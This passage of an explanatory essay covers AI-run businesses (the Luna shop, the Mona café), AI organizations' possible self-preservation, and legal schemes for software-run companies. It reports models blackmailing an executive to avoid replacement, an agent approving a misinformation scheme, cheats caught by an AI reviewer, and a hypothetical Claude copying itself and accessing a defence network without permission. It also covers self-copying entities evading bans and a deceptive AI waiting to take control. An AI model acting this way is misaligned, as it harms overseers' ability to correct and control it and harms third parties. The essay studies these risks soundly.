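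In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna made the recommendation after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit.

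A café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, has had similar trouble. Mona arranged the electricity, the suppliers and a permit for outdoor tables. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in its first weeks the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days failed to order bread. It also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them the AI cost at least as much to run as the café earned.

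The agents have been better at setting up a business than at running it from day to day, when they have to remember what they did last week. But this evidence comes from only a few shops, with no similar human-run shops for comparison, and a quiet café might have lost money under a human manager too.

### Which failures of human organizations recur?

The agent that approved a misinformation scheme in Shen's software team checked what a reviewer normally checks, and nobody had the task of dealing with the wider problem. The boatswain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* behaved in much the same way. The ship capsized because it had sailed with its bow doors open. The sailor responsible for closing them was asleep, and the boatswain was on the car deck before the ship left but didn't close them because it wasn't his job.

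Review can work if the reviewer has one clear rule to apply. Vaid's AI reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it was checking and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Project Vend's AI chief executive, which had to balance profit against being nice to customers, was a much weaker check.

Human organizations also ignore and isolate people who object. But an agent in Shen's consultancy could only send another email, whereas Richardson could resign in public and Google's engineers could take their skills elsewhere.

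Other familiar failures are missing or reversed. Merton's officials clung to rules that had stopped making sense, whereas Luna forgot a sensible rule it had written. None of these experiments found agents seeking pay or position, as Michels's and Niskanen's officials did. Anthropic suspects that its shopkeeper failed largely because training had made it too eager to please, a fault people rarely find in bureaucracies.

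### Has an AI organization tried to keep itself going?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have found an AI organization acting to prolong its own existence. The experiments described here weren't designed to test for this, so they are only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

Andon Market and the café have lasted for months, although they don't earn enough to cover their costs. Andon Labs keeps them open because it wants to see what the agents will do, much as the Rath meatpacking plant was kept open for a reason other than profit.

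An AI shopkeeper that tries to stay solvent may only be following its instructions. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions for the first Project Vend shop, which told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after Andon Market opened, the shop's agent, Luna, recognizes that the shop could fail and that novelty won't sustain a three-year lease. This shows that Luna could describe a threat to the business, but a manager told to make a profit would have to consider the lease whether or not it cared about the shop's survival.

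Some evidence comes from experiments on individual models, which Anthropic published in 2025. Models acting as an email assistant in a fictional company often blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, protecting themselves against the company's interests. An organization full of such agents might become hard to close for the reason Michels gave, which is that its members wanted to keep their positions.

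A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell half of a set of simulated consultancies that they will close when the current project ends, and tell the other half that they will continue regardless. If only the threatened ones dragged out the work or pressed the client for another contract, the threat would explain the difference. The researchers could then read every message to see whether one agent had pushed for this or whether it had emerged from how the agents worked together. They couldn't rely entirely on the agents' stated reasons, however, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

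## Could a company legally run with no people in it?

Andon Market has an AI manager, but people own the business and can close it. A company with no people in it would have no human owners or directors either. British law rules this out, because every company must have at least one human director. The rules for a common type of American company are looser, and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether those rules already allow a company that consists of little more than a contract and a program.

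### Bayern's four steps

The American type is the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, aren't normally liable for its debts. They run it under a private contract called an operating agreement, which can replace many of the standard rules. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested in 2014 that this contract could hand the company's decisions to software. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the method and defends it against critics:

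1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

If the program then rents storage from a data centre, the LLC owes the rent. The program isn't a legal person and owns nothing, but the agreement makes its output count as the company's decision. Peter French thought a corporation could act because it had rules for what counted as its decisions, and this company would have such rules but no directors.

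The program could be quite simple, as long as it can deal with lawsuits, since a company that doesn't respond to one can lose by default. Bayern suggests the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend the company.

### Would a court accept it?

Most of the dispute is about whether a company can continue after its founder withdraws and leaves it without members. Blackstone thought that a corporation ended when all its members died. Many states have adopted a model LLC law with a similar rule, under which a company must dissolve after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that this rule is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. Virginia sets no default time limit.

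Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, points out that New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that a definition can't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules let an LLC survive for a time without members. Some states also let people register an LLC before it has any members, so lawyers can keep ready-made companies "on the shelf" for clients.

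So a company without members isn't a contradiction. But shelf companies are meant to lack members only temporarily, so they are weak evidence that legislators intended to allow companies to remain without members permanently.

Scherer also expects courts to reject the arrangement as absurd. Bayern asks what they would do instead. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out about the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The seller got the agreed price and the neighbours have lost nothing, so it is hard to see what either could sue for. This is a good argument against a suit by the neighbours, but the state could object without having lost money, and a court could close the company without reversing the sale. Bayern accepts that the state could still regulate or dissolve the company.

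If courts insisted on members, a founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. The founder could also pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. No proposal could then get more than 980 votes. A member could ask a court to dissolve the deadlocked company, but courts rarely agree.

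*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) reports a small test of whether an ordinary corporation could work the same way. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, registered BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a certificate that abolished its board and put an LLC in charge. Delaware accepted the filing, but this is weaker evidence than a court ruling, since nobody had challenged the arrangement, and LoPucki presumably still controlled the LLC.

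### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if a program makes its decisions without human participation and the program's creator can no longer change it. He thinks such companies are already legally possible and very dangerous. A program on its own can steal money, but it can't easily open a bank account, lease an office or sue a customer. A company would give it a lawful identity, whereas pretending to be a person would be fraud, and somebody might eventually ask to meet that person.

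Bayern argued that this adds little, because a program can already do the same with one willing human helper. LoPucki replies that almost any human helper would refuse to do some things and would fear prison. Helpers are also hard to copy, whereas a program can register another company for as little as $70 and put a copy of itself in charge. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. A program with a copy in each could expect one to survive on average. If the ten decided independently, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

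LoPucki expects these companies to do best in crime, but thinks people might also create them for charity, because charities often ignore their donors' instructions. A program that nobody could alter would prevent goal displacement, but preventing it isn't always desirable. The March of Dimes could look for a new cause after the polio vaccine, whereas a program with fixed orders to pay for a vaccine might have kept paying for one.

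### A-corps

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that AI would run but people would still own. They want to make it easier to hold someone responsible when AI agents cause harm.

In one hypothetical case, a householder lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

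The law would need to identify the person behind the agents, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, and the AI systems to penalize, which they call "thick" identity. They explain the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if both are happy as long as either one succeeds, a court has to punish both. Copies of an AI model could resemble the twins in either case.

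Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. A public register would list its human owners, and an AI manager would hold a digital key that proves an instruction comes from the company. The manager could give other agents more limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with valid credentials would count as the company's act.

The A-corp would own the money and other assets its agents use, including whatever pays for their computing. Someone it harmed could sue it and recover damages from those assets. The owners would have limited liability, though courts could make them pay in cases such as fraud or leaving the company with too little money.

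Arbel and colleagues think that AI managers would then have a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it, since they would need the company's resources for almost any goal. Managers would also be careful about sharing control. An A-corp whose agents worked against each other would waste its money and be unable to buy computing. As in Hannan and Freeman's theory, selection should therefore leave mostly A-corps whose agents pursue compatible goals, even if nobody had managed to design them that way.

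The threat of losing its assets deters a company more when it has more to lose. Suppose an A-corp could make $50,000 from a fraud, with a 10% chance of getting caught and losing everything. If it starts with $10,000, the fraud leaves it with $54,000 on average, so it gains by cheating. If it starts with $1 million, the fraud leaves it with $945,000 on average, so it does better by staying honest. Owners who regularly withdraw the profits would therefore weaken the deterrent.

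Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that a deceptive AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop obeying. They reply that A-corps would lead AI to gather resources where authorities could see and confiscate them. An AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals would also have less reason to break the law, and other A-corps that profited from a stable legal system would have a reason to help stop one that attacked it. They don't claim that this would solve the whole problem. A-corps would help most while courts could still enforce their orders, but the objection is about what happens once they can't. Tim Maly's imaginary AI also behaved well until it could take control of its own reward.

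They also discuss whether successful A-corps would gradually disempower people by controlling more and more of the economy. They answer that someone will receive the profits from automation, and that without A-corps it may be a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could keep AI out of critical sectors or limit how large an A-corp could grow. These measures rely on governments continuing to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to listen less once they no longer need people's work and taxes, and the A-corp proposal doesn't remove that danger.

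### The case against a legal shield

Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person but argues that none should do so now. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim compensation from the car, which might own nothing. An ordinary corporation has people behind its decisions, but AI developers could build a system to act independently and then say they hadn't controlled it.

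Chesterman would rather require AI systems to be traceable, impose strict duties to supervise them, and make sure money is available to compensate victims. AI can already take part in business without being a legal person, since the law treats a contract made by software as the act of whoever uses it.

This is a strong objection to Bayern's company, which would have no owners to pursue. It is weaker against A-corps, which would have registered owners and assets of their own. Chesterman allows that corporate structures for AI systems might be acceptable if the limits on liability were transparent and followed the usual rules.

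But A-corps would still limit what their owners have to pay. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That argument would have been stronger if the chatbot had been a separate company. Arbel and colleagues could reply that the airline would still have been liable because it had authorized the chatbot to deal with customers, but the passenger would have had to argue that point too.

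*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system without this shield. A public register would list each AI system as a legal object and link it to an identified legal person.

### What the law allows

As of December 2026, no country appears to have passed a law specifically to allow a company with no people in it. Wyoming and Tennessee come closest by recognizing decentralized autonomous organizations, which use shared software to make or carry out decisions. However, these organizations normally have members.

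Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. These laws may not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person would be the LLC, not the program. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 came closer to addressing this because it would also bar AI from serving as a company's director or manager.

No court seems to have decided whether software can permanently run a company that has no members. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law, but that ruling didn't address who can run a company. When AI agents cause harm, plaintiffs still sue the organizations responsible for them. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents.

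There is also no public record of a government knowingly registering a company that nobody controls. Such a company could still exist, because operating agreements are usually private and many states don't ask who owns an LLC. A 2021 federal law required most companies to report who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

AI agents can have legal effects without a company of their own. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of agents that do market research for a start-up. They might break a website's terms of use or buy data under a contract, although the law doesn't recognize them as persons.

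### Who could close it, and who would pay?

Perpetual succession means little for a company that has no members to replace. Bayern's company would also lack the people who usually decide whether to sell or close a company, so it could be sold or closed only if its operating agreement let the program make that decision.

The state could still dissolve the company for breaking the law, or for failing to pay a fee or file a report. Bayern points out that even then the company would continue while someone settled its affairs, which can take years. Any money left after paying creditors normally goes to the members. If there were no members, the money would probably go to the state as unclaimed property.

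The company would have to pay for its own computing. In 2018 LoPucki thought a program to run vending machines might need only a computer costing a few hundred dollars and could support itself within months. The program might last for years, but it couldn't adapt much if conditions changed. A company today can rent a much more capable model and pay for what it uses, though it then depends on the supplier.

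Suppose such a company has $6,000 in the bank and its vending machines start losing $1,500 a month. After four months it can't pay its computing bill and, unlike Andon Market, it has no owner to rescue it. The supplier cuts it off and the program stops, but the company stays on the register until a creditor goes to court or the state dissolves it for missing a fee. Until then, it owns the machines and owes rent on the places where they stand, with nobody left to answer the landlords' letters.

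A rich company could last much longer. If it had $1 million invested at 4% a year and spent $30,000 a year on computing, fees and a lawyer, it would have $10,000 left over each year and no owners to pay. It could continue for as long as its investments held up, its bank kept its account open and someone would sell it computing.
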